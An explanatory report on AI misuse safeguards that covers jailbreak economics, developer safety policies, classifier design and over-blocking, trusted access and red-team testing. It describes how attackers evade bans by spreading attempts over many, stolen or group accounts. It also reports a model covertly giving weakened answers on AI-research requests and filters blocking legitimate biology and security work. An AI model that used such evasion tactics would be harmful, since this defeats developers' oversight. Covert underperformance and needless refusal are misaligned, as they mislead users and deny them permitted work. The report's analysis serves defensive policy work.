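With bans, an attacker still needs 1,000 attempts on average but has to spread them over many accounts, making about 20 from each. The table shows how the number of accounts changes with the two probabilities.

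| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that a failure leads to a ban | Success per account | Average accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 17% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% | 51 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% | About 500 |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 6 |
| 0.01% | 5% | 0.2% | About 500 |

Better detection can therefore make up for a weaker filter, and vice versa. But honest users also trigger the filters, which limits how far a developer can raise *d*. If each blocked request had a 5% chance of leading to a ban, a biology student with 20 harmless questions blocked would have a 64% chance of losing their account.

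If the attacker's program sends 100 attempts before anyone reviews the first, each account has almost a 10% chance of success, so the attacker needs about ten accounts instead of 51. Feng and colleagues model such parallel attacks, but without bans.

Bans also protect less when accounts are easy to replace. At a hypothetical price of $20 per new account, the average attacker spends about $1,020 on accounts. If stolen accounts cost a hypothetical $1 each, the total drops to about $51, and the bans are a minor nuisance. A stolen account may also have a long, innocent history.

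Groups can make bans less effective by spreading attempts across their members' own accounts. A forum whose 500 members make two attempts each has roughly the same chance of finding a jailbreak as one person making 1,000 attempts, but each member has only about a 10% chance of being banned.

For these reasons, Wang and colleagues want more research on detecting when one person controls many accounts, and on reliable proof of identity. If a developer can link 51 accounts and ban them together, the attacker is back to having one. But identity is hard to establish. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Nationality is harder to check than whether two accounts share a payment card, but the episode suggests how little a developer may know about its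 users.

### Is the requirement empty if perfect resistance is impossible?

A requirement that safeguards resist jailbreaks may seem impossible to meet if somebody will always find one. Developers broadly accept that somebody will. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved. Schneier on Security goes further and says that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible. A reader objected there that the paper cited in support was about jailbreaks, did not prove the claim, and did not rule out a solution in models built differently.

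The Decoder also reports that prompt injections against Opus 5 in a web browser failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%.

But the objection works only against a demand for perfect safeguards. A developer could instead promise that a skilled team with 50 accounts and one month will not find a universal jailbreak. Red-teamers can try to disprove that, which makes the promise much more meaningful than calling safeguards "robust" without specifying an attacker or budget.

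An imperfect safeguard can still make attacks harder. Anthropic claims that its classifiers make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce", and OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 safeguards focus on making malicious use harder at scale. Both companies are describing their own products, but neither claims that attacks will never succeed.

Safeguards can also limit what an attacker gets from each successful jailbreak. Suppose a weapons project needs answers to 20 questions, and each requires its own narrow jailbreak. At the earlier rates, the attacker needs about 20,000 attempts and 1,000 accounts. If a universal jailbreak worked every time, the attacker would need to find only one.

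An attacker's chance of finishing a project also depends on how reliably the jailbreak works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes an attack that succeeds at least once in a series from one that succeeds every time. If a universal jailbreak works on half of all attempts, and each failure carries the same 5% risk of a ban, the attacker has only about a 38% chance of getting all 20 answers from one account. Otherwise, the developer bans the account partway through the project and has a record of the technique to study.

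Banning an attacker fails when one answer is enough to do the damage, because the ban comes too late. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that monitoring and quick fixes can prevent most of the harm when it builds up over many requests, but not when a single response could be catastrophic.

Slowing attackers down also fails when the extra time, effort and money hardly matter to them, as with some states and the buyers of shared jailbreaks. The delay does little good if the developer doesn't read the logs or takes months to fix what they reveal. When attackers run an open-weight model themselves, the developer can't log their attempts or ban them.

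## What do company policies and laws require safeguards to withstand?

Most rules on AI misuse require developers to have safeguards but don't specify how much effort those safeguards must withstand. Much of the wording comes from the developers' own policies, which they adopted voluntarily and can rewrite.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, allows the release of a model that reaches the "High" capability level only if its misuse safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automatically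 finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. A model that reaches the next level, Critical, also needs safeguards during development.

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A ransomware attack on one hospital would fall far short of that, although OpenAI says its safeguards also cover many lesser harms. The likely attackers vary by subject. The biology threshold concerns novices, while the framework's cybersecurity example is professional hackers who automate and scale up their attacks.

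A model does not have to resist every jailbreak to meet this standard. For each plausible route to severe harm, OpenAI can rely on one or more of three claims:

- Robustness: users cannot get the harmful capability out of the model, even with jailbreaks.
- Usage monitoring: OpenAI will catch or stop misusers before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- Trust-based access: the people who have access will not use the model to cause the harm.

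So OpenAI could in principle release a model that people can jailbreak, if it had good evidence that monitoring would catch them in time. That evidence would be hard to produce for harms that require only one answer from the model.

OpenAI suggests automated and expert red-teaming that measures "success per resources" as the main evidence of robustness. This measure is well suited to assessing resistance to persistent attackers because it relates the testers' results to the resources they used. OpenAI also suggests counting the jailbreaks found in models it has already released. To test its monitoring, the company could measure how long it takes to fix a known jailbreak, or how many accounts red-teamers can create without detection.

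In its 2025 framework, OpenAI also abandoned its older method of rerunning capability tests on the model with safeguards in place. It now calls that method flawed. A model that refused every question would score low, even if a simple jailbreak could still extract the answers.

OpenAI commits to setting an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but its Preparedness Framework contains no figures. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 text, objects that the sections on safeguards generally leave out the level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment." That is a little harsh, since a company that sets thresholds internally still has a standard it can fail to meet. But outsiders cannot tell whether a safeguard passed, or whether OpenAI lowered the threshold after seeing the results.

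OpenAI also makes the final decision. Its Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders appointed by OpenAI's leadership, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and can do so without the group's participation. The main check is a board committee that can reverse decisions. OpenAI may have outside testers attack the safeguards, but only if it considers this warranted and good testers are available.

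Another clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The clause is partly reasonable, because attackers can switch to whichever model is easiest to misuse. However, it also means that how much resistance OpenAI requires can depend on how weak another company's safeguards are.

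### The first Critical model

The 2025 framework did not define adequate safeguards for a Critical model, but it required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company had specified them. This became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described as a rewrite. Most of the changes OpenAI had made by then concerned models acting without authorisation, not people misusing them.

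OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set the requirement on misuse two weeks later. Safeguards "must robustly prevent malicious actors" from obtaining exploits for unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems, or complete attacks on hardened targets, from Astra. This is much easier to test than a requirement to prevent "severe harm", because red-teamers can check whether they obtained a working exploit. But "malicious actors" could mean anyone from a teenager to an intelligence agency, and "robustly" does not specify how much effort the safeguards must withstand.

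OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company does not give the refusal rate that Astra needed for release, so readers cannot tell how narrowly it passed. The 91.5% figure also appears to measure only the model's own refusals, without the classifiers that would check the same requests.

At launch, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cited tests against previously discovered jailbreaks, new rounds of automated red-teaming, and testing by people inside and outside the company, all kinds of evidence that the 2025 framework recommends. However, the overview does not report how often attacks succeed for a given amount of attacker resources, which would be the most useful result for judging resistance to a persistent attacker.

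OpenAI has since added more formal reviews. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic also had a policy requiring specific safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which describes the October 2024 version, lists two main capabilities of this kind: giving meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and doing complex AI research independently. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.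 Such models would need protections beyond AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the existing third tier.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place before releasing a model that had passed a capability threshold, and to reassess the model's capabilities to confirm that those safeguards were sufficient. The ASL-3 standard requires safeguards to withstand "persistent attempts" at misuse. The phrase rules out testing with only a few casual requests, but it does not specify whether the attempts could last an afternoon or a year.

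Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company calls a comprehensive rewrite, took effect in February 2026. Under it, Anthropic publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which contain detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all its deployed models. A report on overall risk could be more informative than a statement that one model met the ASL-3 standard, but it could also make a particular safeguard's failure harder to identify.

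Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it to. This was meant to reassure readers, but it also confirms that some pauses would be optional.

Later that month, version 3.2 gave new powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board. According to Anthropic, the trust can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. By contrast, OpenAI's framework lets the Safety Advisory Group decide whether to seek independent opinions on the evidence. The trust's new powers should make it harder for Anthropic to avoid scrutiny or pick a friendly reviewer, but they do not let it stop a release.

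### What the law adds

California and the European Union impose binding duties on developers of the most advanced models. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet both sets of requirements. OpenAI (2026) introduced it in May as a companion to the Preparedness Framework, which continues to cover practices that go beyond the law. The two documents apply to different models because the duties in the new framework depend partly on how much computing power a developer uses, while those in the Preparedness Framework depend on what a model can do.

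They also define serious harm differently. The risks in the Frontier Governance Framework include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would meet that definition but fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars.

A requirement to have safeguards is different from a requirement to show that they resist attack. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits not to release a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. If it accepts the risk, it documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. The discovery of a new universal jailbreak would be an obvious such condition, but the framework's description of safety mitigations does not mention jailbreaks.

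The EU code is more direct. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to mitigations that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, and gives jailbreaking as an example, but developers still have to work out what "sufficiently" means. California's act sets no level of resistance. It holds developers to what they publish, which may discourage them from publishing precise targets that they could miss.

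Governments can also intervene without a general standard for safeguards, as the US did in June when it restricted access to Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak.

### From a usage rule to a testable requirement

UK AISI has proposed a five-step process for evaluating misuse safeguards. It is voluntary guidance, and developers can use it with any of the policies above:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers they must stop, and what the developer is assuming.
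2. List the safeguards. These include barriers within the system, controls on who can use it, and maintenance that keeps both effective.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards work, for example from red-teaming and static tests. Third parties should collect some of this evidence or check what the developer has collected.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people will develop new jailbreaks after release.
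5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will keep doing so.

UK AISI also sees value in giving the final justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version with sensitive details removed. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example to help developers turn test results into such a justification.

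The first step largely determines whether the later steps are useful. For example, if the ban on cyberattacks is reworded as a requirement that safeguards prevent them, a single success by any user would violate the literal requirement, but developers already accept that some jailbreaks will succeed.

To make the requirement testable, the developer needs to specify the attacker, the access they have, the effort they make, the outcome to prevent and the failure rate it will tolerate. With hypothetical figures, the result might be:

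> A team of three experienced security testers has 50 ordinary paid accounts, 30 days and no inside knowledge of the safeguards. No more than 5% of such teams may obtain from the model a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw in widely used server software.

Changing any of these details changes what the test measures. With one account, the team might lose its access on the first day, so the result would mostly depend on how quickly the developer bans accounts. With 50 accounts, the filters have to withstand a longer attack. Customers with trusted access would need a separate requirement because fewer safeguards apply to them. The example specifies an unknown flaw because an exploit for an old one might give attackers little uplift.

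OpenAI's three texts supply some of these details, but none supplies all five.

| Detail | Preparedness Framework | Requirement for Astra | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Novices in biology; professional hackers as an example in cybersecurity | "Malicious actors" | Novices in biology; small organisations in cybersecurity |
| Access | Depends on the release | Advanced cyber capabilities go to a small group of testers first | Depends on the release |
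| Effort | Measured, but with no stated minimum | Not stated | Not stated |
| Outcome to prevent | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or complete attacks on hardened targets | Harms such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Tolerated failure | Risk "sufficiently" minimised | "Robustly" prevented | Risk within "acceptable" levels |

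The biggest gaps in these requirements are how much effort safeguards must withstand and what counts as failure. Without those details, a developer and a critic could disagree about whether safeguards that an expert broke in two days had met the requirement.

### The case for and against fixed numbers

Fixed numbers in a policy make it possible to tell when a developer misses its own standard. Anthropic's early policy required evaluations every three months. When one set finished three days late, Anthropic reported that it had failed to meet the full letter of the policy. The delay would not have been a reportable failure if the policy had required only "regular" evaluations.

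However, the same review also shows that a precise target is of little use if nobody can measure it, and that a deadline can make the evidence worse. The early policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin meant to ensure that a model would not outgrow its safety tests before the next round. Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. It also extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

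A tolerated failure rate is difficult to measure too. Suppose the developer wants to be 95% confident that no more than 5% of teams would succeed. It would need to see 59 independent teams all fail, because 59 is the smallest *n* for which 0.95^*n* is below 0.05. In the hypothetical requirement, that means 177 skilled testers working for a month. A developer that hired only five teams and saw all of them fail could not rule out, with the same confidence, a success rate as high as 45%. Accepting a 20% failure rate would reduce the number of teams to 14, but running that test on every new model would still be expensive.

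Evaluators also lack a common method. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of standardisation between the British institute's tests and those of its American counterpart. If one evaluator gives its teams better tools than another does, 30 days of resistance could represent very different levels of protection. The same figure can also become easier or harder to meet over time. For example, a safeguard that withstands 30 days of manual attacks might fail much sooner once attackers have good automated tools.

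These are good reasons to revise the numbers regularly and publish the testing method with them, but weaker reasons to publish no numbers. A developer that cannot afford 59 teams can still report how many it used, how long they worked and what they achieved. OpenAI's framework already recommends measuring success relative to resources, so the company could publish those results along with the minimum it requires for release.

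## How do misuse filters work, and what do they cost legitimate users?

A filter set to block more is harder to get past, but it also blocks more harmless requests. Classifiers are central to this trade-off. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier Anthropic research which found that a guarded system's resistance to jailbreaks depends mainly on its classifiers. Anthropic has published two generations of its classifier design, with figures for the drawbacks of each.

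### From written rules to a working filter

Anthropic calls these filters Constitutional Classifiers because their training starts from a "constitution", a written list of what users may and may not get from the model. The rules might allow recipes for mustard, for instance, but not for mustard gas. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company turns such rules into a filter:

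1. Staff write the rules, covering harmless subjects as well as harmful ones.
2. With Claude's help, they generate a large number of example requests and answers for each category.
3. They vary the examples by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. They train two classifiers on the results, one to check requests and one to check answers. To reduce false positives, they also train on harmless questions supplied by a contractor.

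Because the examples are synthetic, Anthropic doesn't have to wait for real attacks to collect training data. When a new kind of attack appears, staff can revise the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. However, invented requests may differ from real ones, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve the classifiers.

Anthropic's first prototype classifiers refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power to be practical. Running the model with an improved version took 23.7% more computing power than running it without classifiers. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's ordinary users, the improved version refused an extra 0.38%, or about 19 conversations, which was too few for the increase to be statistically significant.

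### The 2026 redesign

Testers got past the older design's two separate filters with attacks in which neither the request nor the answer looked harmful by itself. Anthropic therefore replaced them with an exchange classifier, which checks the request and then rechecks it together with the answer as the model writes. The new classifier resisted attacks better but cost about 50% more to run, because Anthropic used a larger classifier to check the answers.

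To reduce compute use, Anthropic put a lighter classifier in front of the stronger one. The lighter classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the stronger classifier. In the first version of this cascade, the lighter classifier used about a third as much compute as the stronger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If one run of the stronger classifier takes one unit of compute, checking 100 exchanges takes about 43 units (33 for the first stage and 10 for the second) instead of 100. The measured saving over the exchange classifier was larger, at 5.4-fold, but Anthropic had also switched to a newer second-stage classifier, which accounted for a threefold saving by itself.

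The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity. As the model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it produces a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

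Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example using Google's open-weight Gemma models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 calculations per token for a probe and 8 billion for a small separate classifier, roughly 20,000 times as many.

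Training the probe is harder than running it. Two conversations might open with the same chemistry question, but only one later turns harmful. Each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score on the harmless opening. Anthropic's method gives most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, which lets it score the opening as safe. It also averages scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd word doesn't trigger a block.

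When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe's 55% of the weight. The combination works better than either detector alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. This partly addresses Wang and colleagues' concern that an extra safeguard adds little if it fails on the same requests as the others.

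The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' figures for all four systems, which cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| System | Computing cost relative to older design | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate filters | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

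Anthropic's claim of a 40-fold saving compares the final version with the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. The final version costs about 1/29 as much as the older design. If the older design added about 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 system did, the final version would add less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the classifiers and the models they guarded were different.

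The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment in December 2025, in which Anthropic recorded what the filter would have blocked in real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. When Anthropic reran the older design, it refused 0.073%, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third. The paper's comparison with the 0.38% rate from 2025 suggests a more than sevenfold improvement. The final version also refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier or the first cascade. Its clearest gain for ordinary users is therefore that strong filtering now takes little enough compute to apply to every conversation.

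OpenAI also uses two stages. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI describing the first as a fast classifier that determines whether content relates to biology. Only content on a high-risk subject goes to the second classifier, which uses more compute. A topic filter like this would send a student's homework about cell division to the second stage, whereas Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak. The student could still get an answer under either system, because neither first stage refuses anything by itself.

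### Where to set the threshold

A classifier scores each request, and the system blocks those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic could set its first stage, a probe, to catch the vast majority of examples from its internal red-teaming because a false alarm there only uses some extra computing power. In the December trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic for further checking, and the system would have refused fewer than one in 100 of those exchanges.

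Even a very low error rate at the final stage leads to many wrong blocks, because almost all users are harmless. Suppose a model receives 10 million harmless requests and 100 real attacks a day. A filter with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would wrongly block 5,000 requests a day. The table compares this case with a stricter and a more lenient threshold. The attack numbers are hypothetical.

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Harmless requests blocked | Attacks blocked | Share of blocks that are attacks |
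|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.005% | 500 | 70 | 12% |
| Middle | 0.05% | 5,000 | 95 | 1.9% |
| Strict | 0.5% | 50,000 | 99 | 0.2% |

Each day, the strict threshold stops four more attacks than the middle one but wrongly blocks 45,000 more requests. That could be worthwhile if one of the four attacks might lead to a biological weapon, but probably not if they are all attempts to deface a website.

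Even at the middle threshold, about 98% of blocked requests are harmless, so a single block is very weak evidence that a user is malicious. Reviewing a day's blocks by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 425 hours. This is another reason developers need to look for patterns across many requests before banning anyone.

The average also doesn't show which users are blocked. Suppose biologists send 10,000 of the 10 million requests and receive half of the 5,000 wrong blocks. The filter would wrongly block a quarter of their requests, compared with about one in 4,000 of everyone else's. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which is some evidence of such a skew.

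### What Fable 5 blocks on purpose

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
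| Low-risk dual use | Listing an organisation's public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs, studying how existing malware works | Allow; any blocks are probably false positives |

The categories are based on how much a capability helps attackers compared with defenders, but the division is not always clean. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as methods for evading security software, but blocks them because they could cause harm and are common in real attacks.

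A software flaw moves from the high-risk category to the low-risk one once other widely available models can find it, because Fable 5 then provides less uplift. Anthropic therefore has to keep revising what its filter blocks, even if Fable 5 doesn't change.

At launch, Anthropic set a much larger safety margin than for any earlier model. This was a change from 2025, when the company told TIME, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, that it was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses. After the Amazon report in June, Anthropic added a classifier that it says also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

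Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, states that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This cannot be compared directly with the 0.05% from the December trial, which is a rate per request. If each request had a 0.05% chance of being blocked, a session of 100 requests would have about a 5% chance of at least one block, and a session of five would have about a 0.25% chance.

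Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, so Anthropic's benchmark results for the two models give another indication of how much the safeguards reduce performance for users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. When Fable's safeguards intervened on a benchmark task, a weaker Claude model usually completed it, and Anthropic says this probably lowered the scores. Some of the five-point gap could be chance, but a customer whose work often triggers the filters would see a larger drop than the average.

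### Complaints and revisions

Complaints began within hours of Fable 5's release, and some of the angriest were about a restriction on AI research that users could not see. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about developing advanced AI. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, called the practice "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, objected that it would hold back people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

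By the next day Anthropic had apologised and decided to make the restriction visible, as its cyber and biology blocks already were. The reversal suggests developers will find it hard to withhold feedback from attackers without losing their customers' trust.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Security researchers had already complained about earlier Claude models. A blog post from May 2026, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's vetting of security researchers to the identity checks banks run on customers, and points out that such a system prevents anyone from doing offensive security research from an anonymous account.

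Biology is difficult to filter because legitimate research can closely resemble weapons work. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Similarly, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic says that refining the biology filter before launch, instead of blocking almost the whole subject, would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months.

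Anthropic followed the original training process for the August revision. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It reported that the new classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model in its tests. In September, however, it described the figure more narrowly, as the reduction for harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology.

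Professional biologists gained much less from the change. Fable 5 still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic accepts that it "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers academic laboratories subsidised access to Claude, but researchers in biology and chemistry can still use only its Opus models. Some blocked researchers will look for answers elsewhere. For example, the platform for virologists that Anthropic investigated in May used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

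Anthropic also relaxed the cyber filter in Fable 5.1, and Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interruptions from it per session. Part of this reduction comes from a rule change, since Anthropic now lets people use the model to find software flaws, though not to write exploits for them. The 60% therefore doesn't measure how much better the filter has become at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. The filter still diverts penetration testers' requests.

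### Trusted access as a remedy

A text filter cannot tell a professional tester from a criminal who sends the same request, so trusted access relies on checking who is asking. In 2025 Anthropic vetted customers for this access by hand, examining whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its information.

The most prominent example is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to give access to its Mythos models to selected organisations that secure some of the world's most important software. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the aim was to let them find and fix flaws before attackers had models of similar ability. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the project had about 50 organisations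 before Anthropic expanded it in June. OpenAI's counterpart for cybersecurity is called Daybreak.

Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program with a wider membership. Since October, it has offered three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes as follows:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | User limit | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Individuals and organisations | None by default | Two days |
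| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals applying for access need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations seeking Red Team Access must run background checks on staff and provide evidence of their security work. For Specialized Access, the US government helps review each application. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage. Anthropic warns that its filters may still block permitted work by approved users.

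Approval for cybersecurity work changes only the cyber safeguards, so an approved penetration tester gets no extra help with virology. Anthropic has set up a separate programme with the US government to offer biologists Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research. The programme had enrolled only its first participants when Anthropic released the model.

A developer can also give people the results of a powerful model without letting them prompt it. In August Anthropic began using Mythos 5 in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with proposed patches. The customer cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit. This should be much harder to misuse than direct access, and it helps defenders who could not pass the stricter checks. It is less useful to a penetration tester, who may need an exploit to show that a flaw is real.

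### Stolen accounts and excluded researchers

Trusted access makes some accounts much more valuable to thieves. With a stolen Red Team account, a thief could get help with exploits that would require a jailbreak on an ordinary account. In 2025, Anthropic was already paying outside companies to watch black markets for leaked credentials.

Limiting the number of users reduces the risk that an account is compromised. Suppose each user has a 1% chance per year of losing control of their account. With 75 users, the chance that at least one account is compromised is 1 − 0.99^75, or about 53%. With 25 users, it is about 22%. This is why an organisation should not give every employee its highest level of access.

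Anthropic also requires members to use multi-factor authentication and, where a tier allows API keys, to replace them at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random point in those seven days works for another three and a half days on average, unless somebody notices first. That is enough time for a fast attacker, since the criminals in one of the break-ins described earlier needed only about three hours to get from a stolen credential to control of the victim's cloud systems. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived or static keys for Defense Access, and it already requires customers with higher access to turn keys off in its developer console.

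Strong login checks do not stop an approved user who turns malicious. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data to check for misuse, but it exempts some organisations. It is also introducing a system in which business customers store the data themselves and, by default, carry out any human review. This protects confidential work, but a company would be responsible for investigating its own staff.

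Vetting can also exclude people with good reasons to use the model. A small penetration-testing firm without a recognised credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide evidence of recent work, so a new firm cannot qualify even if its staff are skilled. Independent researchers can get Defense Access but cannot apply for the tiers that cover exploit development. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations had access, so a hospital in Kenya could not have used it.

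The analyst firm Forrester argues in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that restricted access and high prices have widened the divide between "haves and have-nots in cybersecurity". Anthropic partly addresses this by accepting individual open-source maintainers and bug hunters for Defense Access. In August it also announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. These measures help with the cost, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies and can withdraw access at its sole discretion. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence.

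## How are safeguards tested against determined attackers?

The most direct way to test a safeguard against determined attackers is to pay people to attack it. Anthropic has done this repeatedly with its Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first programme, in which 183 active testers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions for a top prize of $15,000. They spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. How much that result means depends on how Anthropic set up the test.

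### Setting up a test

Testers need a list of requests that must stay blocked. Anthropic used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, choosing ones that were safe to show to testers. Testers reported getting an answer to the easiest question more than 30 times and to the hardest only four times, so a developer could make its safeguards look stronger by picking harder questions. Sharma and colleagues recommend using questions that an attacker would need answered.

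The developer then decides how much to tell testers. Anthropic told its first testers how the system was built, and gave later ones practice questions with the scoring guides. Nasr and colleagues also assume an attacker who knows the design, which is standard in security research. Real attackers would usually know less, and they would also face bans and quick fixes to the flaws they exploit. Anthropic's programmes mainly measured how well the filters hold up on their own.

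Anthropic estimated from its logs how many hours testers worked. It divided the logs into short blocks of time and counted the blocks in which each tester sent at least one request. It chose the block length using 69 testers' own reports of their hours. The average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. "More than 3,000" is therefore a cautious summary, although testers may have exaggerated how long they worked.

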